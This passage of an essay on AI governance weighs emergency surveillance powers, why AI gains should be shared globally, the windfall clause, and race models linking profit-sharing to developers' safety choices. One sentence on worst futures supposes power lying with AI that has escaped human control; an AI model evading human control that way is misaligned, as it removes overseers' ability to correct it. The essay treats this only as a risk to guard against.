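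Moorhouse thinks deals between great powers are the most promising kind but also the hardest to achieve. That seems a good reason to work on inspection and enforcement now, before either side becomes the clear favourite. It is a weaker reason to sign a permanent treaty that relies on untested AI.

### Emergency power over the whole world

Conditional stabilization, one of Bostrom and colleagues' desiderata, raises the same problem in a more extreme form. They imagine that superintelligence might lead to the discovery of a "doomsday device", such as a biological weapon cheap and easy to build. If anyone could destroy humanity, ordinary law enforcement would fail sooner or later. The world would then need someone who could suppress the dangerous knowledge or watch everyone closely.

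These powers are for emergencies only, but nobody could set up worldwide surveillance in the few days after such a discovery, so much of it would have to be built in advance. Bostrom and colleagues even suggest that it might be desirable to favour ways of developing AI that give some actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world. The same advantage would let the actor seize power when there was no emergency. Rivals who feared this might attack first or race to get the advantage themselves.

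Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 5%, and that a good future is worth 100, a permanent dictatorship 20 and extinction 0. Without emergency powers, the expected value is 95. Now suppose that emergency powers would always prevent the catastrophe but would become permanent in 30% of the cases where they were used. An emergency would then have an average outcome worth 76 instead of 0, which raises the expected value by 3.8. But each percentage point of risk that the holder seizes power without an emergency lowers it by 0.76. The powers are therefore worth having only if that risk is below 5%.

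These invented numbers show why a small risk of abuse can outweigh the protection. To reduce this risk, governments could limit the powers to the dangerous technology itself, for instance by controlling the equipment for making viruses, instead of watching everyone. They could also require several countries to approve each use and make the powers lapse unless those countries renewed them. It would also help to adopt MacAskill's proposals that military AI come from several suppliers and refuse to help with coups. But every safeguard slows the response, and a veto could be fatal in a real emergency.

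### Will the people who decide later choose well?

A common argument for preventing extinction is that it keeps every other option open. If humanity survives, later generations can still decide that spreading through space would do more harm than good. By this argument, even someone unsure whether the future will be good has reason to protect humanity now and leave the decision to wiser people.

People chiefly concerned with future suffering object that the option to reconsider is least useful where it is most needed. In the worst futures, power would probably lie with cruel or indifferent rulers, AI that had escaped human control, or competing groups that couldn't coordinate, and none of them would be likely to stop and reconsider. Thoughtful and compassionate people might use the option, but they would probably have avoided most of the suffering anyway.

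Suppose there is a 10% chance that a surviving civilisation will cause suffering on a vast scale, and that one in ten such civilisations would be willing and able to stop. The option to stop then lowers the risk only from 10% to 9%. The objection also affects emergency powers. If a permanent dictatorship is valued at −100 instead of 20, the highest acceptable risk of abuse in the earlier example falls from 5% to about 1%.

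Survival still has value as an option, because later generations may learn something that changes which futures seem good, and even careful people could cause suffering by mistake and then correct it. The objection also doesn't justify making extinction more likely. But it does mean that a policy should get credit for keeping options open only to the extent that the people who inherit them are likely to use them well. For example, a government that prevented extinction by giving a cruel ruler permanent power would have preserved very little of the value of survival.

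There is also reason to decide a few things early. Once settlers had spread across many star systems, messages between them would take years or even millennia, and nobody could easily organise a common response to cruelty. Countries could therefore agree to postpone settlement, and any treaty that divided resources in space could forbid the owners to use them for torture. A lasting ban on torture would remove some options, but hardly any that a wiser generation would want.

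## Why should the benefits be shared with everyone?

A treaty that divides the wealth from AI has to settle who gets a share. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He imagined it starting as a voluntary norm that governments might later write into laws and treaties. Companies could still make ordinary profits, and only earnings above some enormous limit would be shared with everyone.

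The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) include almost the same principle, adding that superintelligence should not serve just "one state or organization". They also cover less advanced AI, which "should benefit and empower as many people as possible".

*AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collects reactions to the principle in its title. The philosopher Patrick Lin worries that such reasoning can justify severe harm to a few people if enough others gain. A policy that enriched 99% of people and ruined the rest might fit the principle's wording, but it would fail the criterion of sharing the benefits with everyone. The AI researcher Susan Craw applies the principle to AI technologies taken together rather than to each product, so a tool that helps only dentists is acceptable if other tools help other people.

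The principles state this aim without giving reasons for it. Four arguments support it, based on compensation, insurance, abundance and the balance of power. These arguments lead to different answers about how much to share and with whom.

### Do people who bear the risk have a claim on the gains?

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If developers elsewhere build superintelligence, she faces the same risk of extinction as they do. But if the project succeeds, they may become immensely rich while she gets nothing. Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the gains that matches her share of the risk.

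A Risk Compensation Principle extends this idea. Under it, policymakers should consider arranging payment for people whom others put at risk, even if the harm never happens. This matters most when compensation would be impossible after the harm, because the victim would be dead or the culprit bankrupt.

The philosopher David McCarthy offers a basis for such claims in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), where he argues that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. This right seems far too strict, since anyone who drives a car endangers the people who live along the road, but McCarthy replies that rights are not absolute. Someone who will die without a certain drug may take a little from a neighbour who is away on holiday, but then owes the neighbour compensation. They would owe nothing if the neighbour had not had a right to the drug all along.

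On this account, imposing a risk is permissible if it does enough good to outweigh the burden on those who bear it. A drive that gives someone a one-in-a-million risk of death needs little justification. A 1% risk of extinction is 10,000 times larger for each person and needs far more. McCarthy thinks some risks are so great that normally no amount of good would justify them. A promise to share the gains therefore can't excuse a reckless launch, just as an offer to pay doesn't entitle anyone to take a neighbour's medicine.

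### Can money make up for a risk of death?

People often accept small risks for money, such as when they take dangerous jobs for higher pay. On Jones's figures, a person would need $100,000 to accept a 1% risk of death. For 8 billion people, that is $800 trillion, almost ten times what the world produced in 2017. No company could pay this in advance, but developers could pay it from the gains if superintelligence succeeded and made the world rich enough. Each person would then need about $101,000, because they would have only a 99% chance of collecting it.

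The girl's family would probably settle for much less than an American family, simply because it is poorer. Using that lower figure would mean paying poor people less for the same danger. Giving everyone an equal share avoids this.

Money also can't make up for every risk. In Jones's model, if extra income quickly adds less to well-being as people get richer, even unlimited income justifies a risk of only 3 to 7%. Longer lives could justify more. If the risk is above a few percent, fair compensation would have to include the medical benefits of AI as well as cash. Those benefits would have to come quickly, since an 80-year-old gains nothing from a treatment that reaches their village in 30 years.

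### Is consent needed too?

Sharing the benefits of AI with people afterwards doesn't make it right to have risked their lives without their consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers for permission, whereas Sam Altman of OpenAI, Häggström writes, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

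A patient can refuse treatment, but if everyone could refuse superintelligence, a single objector could stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same rule would let any resident forbid everyone else to drive through town. But if a majority decides, the minority faces the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström therefore gives up on individual vetoes and asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, signed by more than 100,000 people, likewise demands "strong public buy-in" before anyone may develop superintelligence.

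A US election would still leave out the girl in Azerbaijan, along with everyone else in the roughly 96% of the world's population that isn't American. A treaty between many governments would come closer to general consent, though not every government represents its people.

Voters would also have to know the total risk they were accepting. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. After 35 releases at 2% each, the total risk of extinction would exceed 50%.

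The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that people may expose someone to a risk if this is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This test requires neither unanimity nor a vote. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each of them gets to drive. The girl doesn't endanger AI developers in return, so the arrangement can work to her advantage only if she gets some of the benefits. Sharing the benefits is therefore part of what makes the risk acceptable, and she has a claim to a share even if most of the world has voted for the launch.

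### Would charging for risks stop useful inventions?

An essay in Noema proposes making AI companies pay for the harm they cause, which is one way to apply the compensation argument. According to the essay, the general law that now applies in the United States holds developers liable only if they neglect well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm.

Bostrom and colleagues warn that making AI developers pay for the risks they impose can backfire if they earn nothing from the wider benefits. Suppose a medical AI would earn its developer 10 and be worth 50 to other people, but expose them to a risk that costs them 30. Society would gain 30 overall, but if the developer had to pay for the risk, it would lose 20 and abandon the project. In this case, it would be better not to charge the developer for the risk, even without paying it for the wider benefits. But if the benefit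 to others were only 5, society would lose 15, and the charge would rightly stop the project.

If a tenth of the profits were taken, the developer of the medical AI would still earn 9, so the project would remain worthwhile. The developer of the harmful system would also earn 9, so this wouldn't stop that project. Sharing profits can therefore compensate people without discouraging much innovation, but regulators would need another way to stop projects that are too dangerous.

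### Insurance while nobody knows who will win

The insurance argument appeals to self-interest and doesn't depend on anyone having a right to compensation. It works for the same reason as the early deal between the United States and China in Moorhouse's example, but with more parties.

Suppose ten parties are developing AI, and each has an equal chance of ending up with 1,000 units of wealth while the other nine get one unit each. Under log utility, each party values this gamble as much as a guaranteed 1000^0.1 × 1^0.9, or about two units. This guaranteed amount is called the certainty equivalent. Now suppose all ten promise in advance that the winner will give away a tenth of the prize, split equally among the others. The winner keeps 900 units, and each of the others has about 12.1 instead of one. The certainty equivalent rises to 900^0.1 × 12.1^0.9, or about 19 units.

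The promise helps because a party with one unit gains far more well-being from 11 extra units than a party with 1,000 loses by giving up 100. It doesn't create any wealth, since the average is 100.9 units with or without it.

| Share of the prize given away | Winner keeps | Each other party has | Certainty equivalent | A favourite gains if its chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | – |
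| 1% | 990 | 2.1 | 4 | 99% |
| 10% | 900 | 12.1 | 19 | 96% |
| 50% | 500 | 56.6 | 70 | 85% |
| 90% (equal split) | 100.9 | 100.9 | 101 | 67% |

Most people can't easily buy this kind of insurance. They could try to buy shares in every AI company, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that some are private or secret, and that the winners may grow too fast for investors to change their holdings in time. A family with no savings couldn't buy shares at all.

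### What happens once there are favourites?

The last column of the table shows that the argument still holds when the parties know a good deal about who will win. A party with a 90% chance of winning would still gain by promising a tenth of the prize, though not by promising to split it equally. The more likely a party is to win, the less it will be willing to promise, and a party that already knows it will win has no selfish reason to promise anything.

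Parties with no chance of winning are in a worse position. Suppose two of the ten each have a 50% chance and the other eight have none. Without a deal, each front-runner values its prospects at about 32 units. That value rises to 104 if the winner shares a tenth of the prize among all nine others, and to 301 if the winner instead gives the whole tenth to the other front-runner. The front-runners therefore have good reason to insure each other but no selfish reason to include anyone else, and most of humanity is in the same position as the other eight.

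John Rawls avoided this problem by imagining people who choose the rules of society without knowing who they are. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi, who had the idea earlier, assumed each person had an equal chance of ending up in any position, and expected them to choose the rules with the highest average well-being. In either version, the girl in Azerbaijan would count as much as a shareholder in OpenAI. But real shareholders know who they are, so asking them to ignore it is an appeal to fairness, which someone who cares only about their own interests can reject.

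Including the outsiders would leave the front-runners only slightly worse off, though. If the winner gave 100 units to the other front-runner and ten to each of the eight outsiders, the front-runners' certainty equivalent would fall from 301 to 288. Each outsider would have 11 units instead of one.

### Why does abundance make a little generosity so important?

Bostrom and colleagues consider giving everyone in the world $40,000 a year, which would cost $304 trillion for 7.6 billion people. The world economy produced less than half of that in 2017, about $81 trillion, or $128 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. If the economy grew to about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, the same income would take only 5% of it.

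That requires about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace it would take 210 years. At 10% growth a year, it would take 44 years. Robin Hanson has argued that after machines reach human-level intelligence, the economy could double every year or every month, in which case it would take six years or six months.

A basic income is a harder choice today. Five percent of world output in 2017 would have given each person only about $530 to $840. A more generous payment would take a much larger share of output and might lead many people to stop doing work that society still needs. Extreme abundance would weaken all these objections.

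Suppose a state is so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life. Under one plan, it has an equal chance of giving away 10% or nothing. Under another, it is certain to give 0.1%. The first plan gives 50 times as much on average but leaves the rest of the world poor half the time, so the second is much better. The most important aim is to avoid a future in which whoever controls the wealth gives nothing. Bostrom and colleagues therefore include "epsilon-magnanimity" among their criteria, using the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

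The idea extends to other aims that require few resources and that few people oppose. A government that cares only slightly about animals may allow factory farming while its people are poor, because it makes meat cheaper. Once they are rich enough, even slight concern will lead the government to discourage it. A government with no concern for animals won't do so, however rich its people become. To guard against such indifference, people could make sure that many actors with different values each keep some influence, or that any single dominant actor is at least a little generous. The first is safer because it doesn't depend on one actor's character.

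AI wealth today is far below this scale. In June 2026 Senator Sanders introduced a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund, which he estimates would be worth about $7 trillion. According to The Next Web (2026), the fund would pay a dividend of 5% a year, or about $1,000 for each American. Paying each American $40,000 a year would take a fund almost 40 times larger. The abundance argument is therefore a reason to secure promises about future wealth while that wealth is still hypothetical and easy to give away, rather than a reason to expect large payments now.

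### What if workers lose their bargaining power?

A basic income that used 5% of the $6 quadrillion economy would leave enough to give a million owners almost $6 billion a year each. Everyone else might live comfortably and still have no say in how society works.

Workers have influence today partly because other people need their labour. They can strike, and governments need the taxes they pay. If AI can do nearly all work, workers lose that influence along with their wages. Another Noema essay predicts that wealth will go mainly to those who "own the robots". Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as writing that the main challenge will be finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits, not encouraging growth. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that he thinks taxes on AI companies or capital gains may have to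 pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

But income that depends on someone else's decision is not secure. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Most Alaskans have other income, but people who lived entirely on such a payment, and whose labour nobody needed, would have little to bargain with if a government cut it.

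The insurance argument applies to power as well as money. Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would much rather be certain to control their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. That preference is a reason to guarantee rights and distribute votes or shares widely, rather than rely on payments alone.

Sanders's bill partly does this, because a public commission would vote the fund's shares and choose company directors. But it risks moving power from a few companies to one government. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the state would gain major control over AI companies and a motive never to let them fail. 鲍, in the Chinese business article *美国版“AI全民红利”*, reports a warning from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, that government ownership could lead to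 a surveillance system that scores citizens on their behaviour.

The bill addresses part of this. It forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company, although Congress could still do so with other money. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. But the Supreme Court ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission in June, so the limit on dismissals might not last. If the aim is to spread power, several separate funds, or shares that citizens own and vote themselves, would work better. Sales of those shares would need some limit, or citizens might part with them for very little, as Russians did with their vouchers in the 1990s.

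### Do the developers deserve the gains?

Investors and researchers risked their money and years of work on AI. Many people think those who create wealth by voluntary exchange are entitled to keep it, however much it is.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, so its wealth must benefit humanity. His bill lists books, songs, journalism, computer code and everyday conversations among the sources. This is a good reason to doubt that the companies deserve all of the wealth, but it's a poor basis for deciding how much they owe. A novelist also learns from other people's books but doesn't owe the public half of the royalties. The argument also doesn't explain why the public should get 50% rather than 5%, the share of OpenAI that Altman has proposed giving to a public fund, according to the British magazine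 Prospect.

Two other replies are stronger. First, if the leading developer is only a few months ahead, as Bostrom estimates, someone else would soon have built much the same system. The leader has then brought the benefits forward by only a few months, which deserves a large reward but not a permanent claim to most of the world's wealth. Second, ownership doesn't include a right to endanger other people. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick recognised this as a problem for his own tradition, in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Anyone who holds that view can't easily dismiss a small risk of death imposed without consent. People who care most about property therefore have reason to accept the compensation argument, even if they reject every appeal to equality.

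A fairer complaint is that a sudden tax of half a company's stock changes the rules for people who have already invested. A promise made before anyone invests avoids this problem, because investors can account for it in the price they pay.

### Should a country's own citizens come first?

Most plans to share AI wealth would benefit only one country's people. In June 2026 President Trump said he was interested in making the American public partners in the leading AI companies. An official in South Korea's presidential office has suggested a "citizen dividend" from AI profits. Sanders's bill is based on the idea that AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity, but it provides payments only for people in the United States. Voters seem to support sharing AI wealth. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports on a survey in which 69% supported making AI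 companies hand half their stock to a public wealth fund.

A government has reasons to put its own citizens first. It answers to its voters, whose taxes paid for research and whose jobs may disappear. While the total to be shared is small, dividing it worldwide would also leave little for each person. The dividend from a $7 trillion fund would pay each American $1,000 a year if only Americans shared it, but about $44 a person if everyone in the world did.

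But special duties to citizens don't cancel the duty not to harm foreigners. A town may spend its taxes on its own schools, but it may not dump its waste in the next town's river. The girl in Azerbaijan has a claim because Americans would be exposing her to a risk, not because she needs help. A nationalist can accept that claim while still giving citizens priority in everything else. The conflict shrinks as the economy grows, since a tiny percentage of it would be enough for foreigners. A sensible compromise would be to start with national dividends but reserve a fixed share of any gains above a very high level for the rest of the world.

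### Will low prices spread the gains anyway?

New technologies have often reached ordinary people without any plan to share profits. Companies compete, prices fall, and eventually poor people can buy what only the rich could once afford. If AI made expert medical advice almost free, a village without a doctor might gain more from that than from any dividend.

This works as long as people have enough to spend. Suppose a year's necessities cost $10,000 and a worker earns $20,000. AI then lowers the price of those necessities to $1,000. If the worker's income falls to $4,000, they can buy four times what they need instead of twice, and are better off. If it falls to $500, they can buy only half of what they need. Some prices also may not fall. AI can't create more land in a crowded city, and the owners of AI may bid up the price of that land.

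*Prospect* argues that there may be little profit to share, because AI companies spend enormous sums and often invest in one another. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) argues that these companies are very different from the industries that finance public funds in Norway and Alaska, and sees no need for a new kind of policy. A government that relied only on AI stock could end up with very little.

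If competition between AI companies keeps profits low, their customers get much of the benefit through low prices. If one company wins and can charge what it likes, its profits will be enormous and customers will get much less of the benefit through prices. A promise to share very large profits would cost almost nothing in the first case and would pay out in the second, when people would need it most.

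## Does sharing the gains make AI development safer?

A promise to share the gains could also change how companies behave before anyone has won. Suppose two companies are racing for a prize of 100, and careful testing would lower one company's chance of winning from 50% to 30%. If the winner takes everything, testing lowers that company's expected winnings by 20. If the winner keeps 60 and the loser gets 40, testing lowers them by only 4. The company then has more reason to run the tests, because it would still get 40 if it lost.

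If this works in practice, even someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe has a reason to support sharing.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known version of such a promise. Long before it had a serious prospect of enormous profits, an AI company would sign a binding contract to donate part of any it later earned for the benefit of humanity. The donation rates would rise in brackets, like those of an income tax, as the company's profits grew as a share of world output. The rates below are only an illustration.

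| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket.

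Directors of an American company must act in its interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise to give away half a trillion dollars would still be legal in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, because courts there judge a decision by its expected cost at the time. In their example, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. After discounting, the promise would have cost it about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might gain goodwill from employees, customers and governments.

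This defence weakens as large profits become more likely. If a company had a 10% chance of owing the same sum every year, starting ten years from now, the same method would put the cost at about $170 billion. Directors would find it much harder to justify spending that amount on goodwill. Like the deal between great powers, the clause is easiest to agree on early.

A signatory might also try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary or selling its AI to a company that hadn't signed. The contract could cover the whole corporate group, and the proceeds of a sale would count as profit. Investors are a harder problem, because they may prefer companies that haven't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the donation in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on profits, but they concede that if the clause unavoidably created perverse incentives, it might not be worth pursuing.

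The most serious problem is that a company with profits this large would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten officials or use its own AI to win every lawsuit. The contract could give the recipients shares in the company and access to the same AI for their legal case. These safeguards would help in a working legal system, but they couldn't force payment from a company that no longer had to obey the courts.

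### When would companies sign?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to the 2016 AI race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each company has a given capability and chooses a level of safety, s, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival wins safely, the company gets 1 − e, where e measures how bad it considers that outcome compared with a disaster.

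Suppose the companies know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety to s − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. By staying behind it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. If it chose more, the runner-up would overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

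The clause makes overtaking less attractive. If the winner donates a share τ of the prize, and companies consider donating the prize d times as bad as a disaster, e shrinks to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

The table gives the results of these formulas for the same race, with d set to 0.2, so companies value a donated dollar 80% as much as one they keep.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
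|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 56% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | Under 1% | 0.87 | 0.69 |

Both companies gain from a large pledge because it makes them much more likely to survive to enjoy the prize. But under the illustrative brackets, the company with $5 trillion in profits would donate only about 10%. A donation of that size could help a great many people, though it would barely reduce the risk from the race in this example.

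Companies might instead sign before they know who is ahead. They would then have to pledge the whole prize to guarantee full safety in every case. They would still sign if they feared the race more than they disliked donating the prize. The next table shows the limit on that dislike when e is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Number of companies | Average risk of disaster without the clause | Companies sign if donating the prize is at most this bad, compared with a disaster |
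|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 42% |
| 3 | 32% | 54% |
| 5 | 45% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 81% |

Companies are therefore more willing to sign the clause when competition is more dangerous, because a race without it is then worth less to them. With three or more companies, they would sign even if they liked the donation slightly less than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues also conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead, but their own formulas cast doubt on this. If two companies pledge the whole prize and consider donating it 40% as bad as a disaster, the clause is worth 0.6 to the leader. A leader far enough ahead to choose a safety level above 0.6 without the clause would do better without it, which would be the case in about 72% of races under the table's assumptions. A smaller pledge would still make both companies better off, unless the leader could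 already choose full safety.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one secret or foreign project could block it. In the model, companies know exactly how much safety their choices provide, whereas real developers disagree widely about the risk. The model also assumes that the winner pays, but a company that preferred the clause to a dangerous race may still want to keep the money after winning.

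Nobody has observed AI companies racing under a windfall clause, so the claim that it would make them more careful comes from theoretical models. Some experimental evidence does exist for the pressure the clause is meant to relieve. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind, in a race where unsafe moves bring faster progress and the loser gets none of the prize. Researchers could test sharing by repeating the experiment and giving the loser part of the prize.

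### How large must the loser's share be?

Two other models suggest that sharing a small part of the gains does little to make development safer. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) considers two rivals deciding when to launch an advanced AI. Suppose a launch costs 1 and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 100. Counting both sides' losses, launching is worthwhile only if success is worth at least 23. But if the winner takes everything, each side will launch once success is worth 1.1. Each would lose just as much in a disaster if its rival launched first, so fear of disaster gives it no reason to let its rival do so.

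In this example, giving the loser 10% of the prize raises the launch threshold only from 1.1 to 1.4. A 40% share raises it to 5.6, and the threshold reaches 23 only when the loser gets almost 48%. A greater possible disaster requires a more equal split.

Even an equal split leaves another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose one side thinks its own AI has a 10% chance of causing the disaster and its rival's has a 15% chance. Launching first then reduces its expected loss by 5, however the money is divided. Inspections that gave each side good reason to trust the other's safety work would address this motive better than payments.

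Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more optimistic about partial sharing. In Gan's model, three labs compete for a prize, but each also has a stake that keeps its value whoever wins, unless there is a catastrophe. When the prize makes up half of the industry's total value, the labs spend 50% of their computing on research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. When it makes up a quarter, they spend about 8%, and the risk falls to 49%.

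That is a large improvement, but a rule holding all three labs to the pace that is best for them jointly would reduce the risk to 6%. The 75% is an assumption taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, and it is far above typical answers in surveys of researchers. The comparison still suggests that sharing profits would be a poor substitute for an enforceable limit on speed.

### Why does it matter what they share?

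The discussion so far has assumed that the winner shares money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, distinguishes three things that countries could share: resources, access and profits. A country that receives resources such as chips can build its own AI, while one that receives access can use a system that someone else controls.

Sharing knowledge could in theory end the race. If every lab in Gan's model published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the best common pace. In practice, labs might publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read what they published.

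Publication could also help people who aren't in the race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that reckless or malicious groups could cause artificial pandemics or major cyberattacks if advanced AI spreads to them. If every organisation with a dangerous model had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, the yearly risk would be 0.5% with five such organisations and 63% with 1,000.

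For this reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips, preventing smuggling, and keeping the weights of potentially catastrophic models away from rogue groups. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Sharing weights is harder to reverse than sharing money, because a government can stop future payments but can't take back every copy of a model.

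*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways for a group of allied countries to share a jointly built model. Users everywhere could connect to it on central computers, or the alliance could give a copy to a licensed organisation in each country. Running the model centrally makes it easier to refuse dangerous requests and cut off users who make them. Local copies give each country more independence but create more opportunities for theft.

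Even cooperation on safety can spread AI capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that joint research may reveal sensitive information or help a rival catch up. For example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage AI could do to it.

Sharing nothing is also risky, because countries left out have more reason to build their own systems and less reason to accept safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses offering AI resources and technology to countries that join a safety agreement. This could reduce the number of competitors if those countries were content to use someone else's AI. But a country that feared losing access in a political dispute might start its own project anyway. Guaranteed access would reassure it, but the guarantee would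 still need to let the provider block dangerous uses.

### Which proposals would slow a race?

The table compares the main proposals. The last column gives the effect that the models and incentives suggest, since nobody has measured it.

| Proposal | What changes hands | Who receives it | When the promise binds | Likely effect on racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Up to half of profits above very high thresholds | People worldwide, through a fund | When a company signs | Small at the illustrative rates, larger if companies pledge most of the prize |
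| Sanders's public wealth fund | Half the stock of the largest AI companies | People in the United States | If Congress passes the bill | Little from the dividends, but the fund's votes could slow or speed development |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% of the company | The American public | If the company and the government agree | Very small |
| Tax on AI profits | Money | Usually residents of the taxing country | When the law takes effect | Slower if the rate rises steeply with profits |
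| Tax on computing | Money | Usually residents of the taxing country | When the law takes effect | Slower at home, with an advantage for untaxed rivals |
| Cap on investors' returns | Profits above the cap | A charity or public fund | When investors buy in, unless the company later changes its structure | Weakens investors' interest in total victory |
| International benefit-sharing | Money, access or chips | Countries that join an agreement | When they join | Fewer new projects if access satisfies them, but more if they receive chips |

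A public fund can collect a lot of money without changing how fast companies race. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a company's shareholders and losing is worth 10. If the public takes half the stock of every company, those values fall to 50 and 5, so winning is still worth ten times as much as losing. In Gan's model, this leaves the speed of development unchanged. A 50% tax on only the value above 10 would leave the winner with 55 and the loser with 10. Winning would then be worth only 5.5 times as much, which weakens the incentive to win. For safety, the ratio between what winners and losers keep matters more than the total the public collects.

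The fund's votes could matter more, since Sanders wants the government to use them to block decisions that would hurt Americans. An owner of half of every leading company gains little when one beats another, so it could tell them all to slow down. But the government might also want them to beat China, and voters who received a yearly dividend might oppose anything that reduced it.

Revenue from AI companies can complicate a government's role as their regulator. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. The government therefore earns more when the companies sell more chips to its main rival. News of the talks about a 5% government stake in OpenAI came six days after the company delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. With such a stake, the government would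 profit from the success of a company it regulates.

Some funds would also pay for faster development. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), by a British member of parliament, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI infrastructure as well as share the wealth. This might give Britain a fairer share of the gains, but new data centres would add to the computing power available for the race to develop AI.

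Companies can also change their structure. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A company's promise is more credible if outsiders can enforce it and the company can't cancel it on its own.

Plans that share wealth within one country do little to reduce competition between countries, because a Chinese developer gains nothing from a dividend paid to Americans. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) lists several ways to share profits across borders, including royalties, tax treaties and internationally governed funds. To weaken the race between the United States and China, such an arrangement would have to guarantee each country a large part of the other's gains. The safest things to share would be money and access that the provider can monitor, since neither requires handing over the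 model.

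## What should be done when the criteria conflict?

Sharing the gains can serve safety and fairness at once, but many other policies help with one criterion at the expense of another.

Delay costs lives, since some people will die waiting for a superintelligence that might have saved them.

Central control lowers some risks but concentrates power. If only two supervised companies could train advanced models, inspectors could watch both, and fewer reckless groups would have the technology. But the people who ran or supervised those companies would be enormously powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that a flaw in a model everyone uses would appear everywhere at once, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Releasing models openly spreads power more widely but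 would make a superintelligence harder to contain.

Flexibility weakens promises. A legislature that can repeal a bad AI law next year can also cancel a dividend that people live on.

### One choice, several rules

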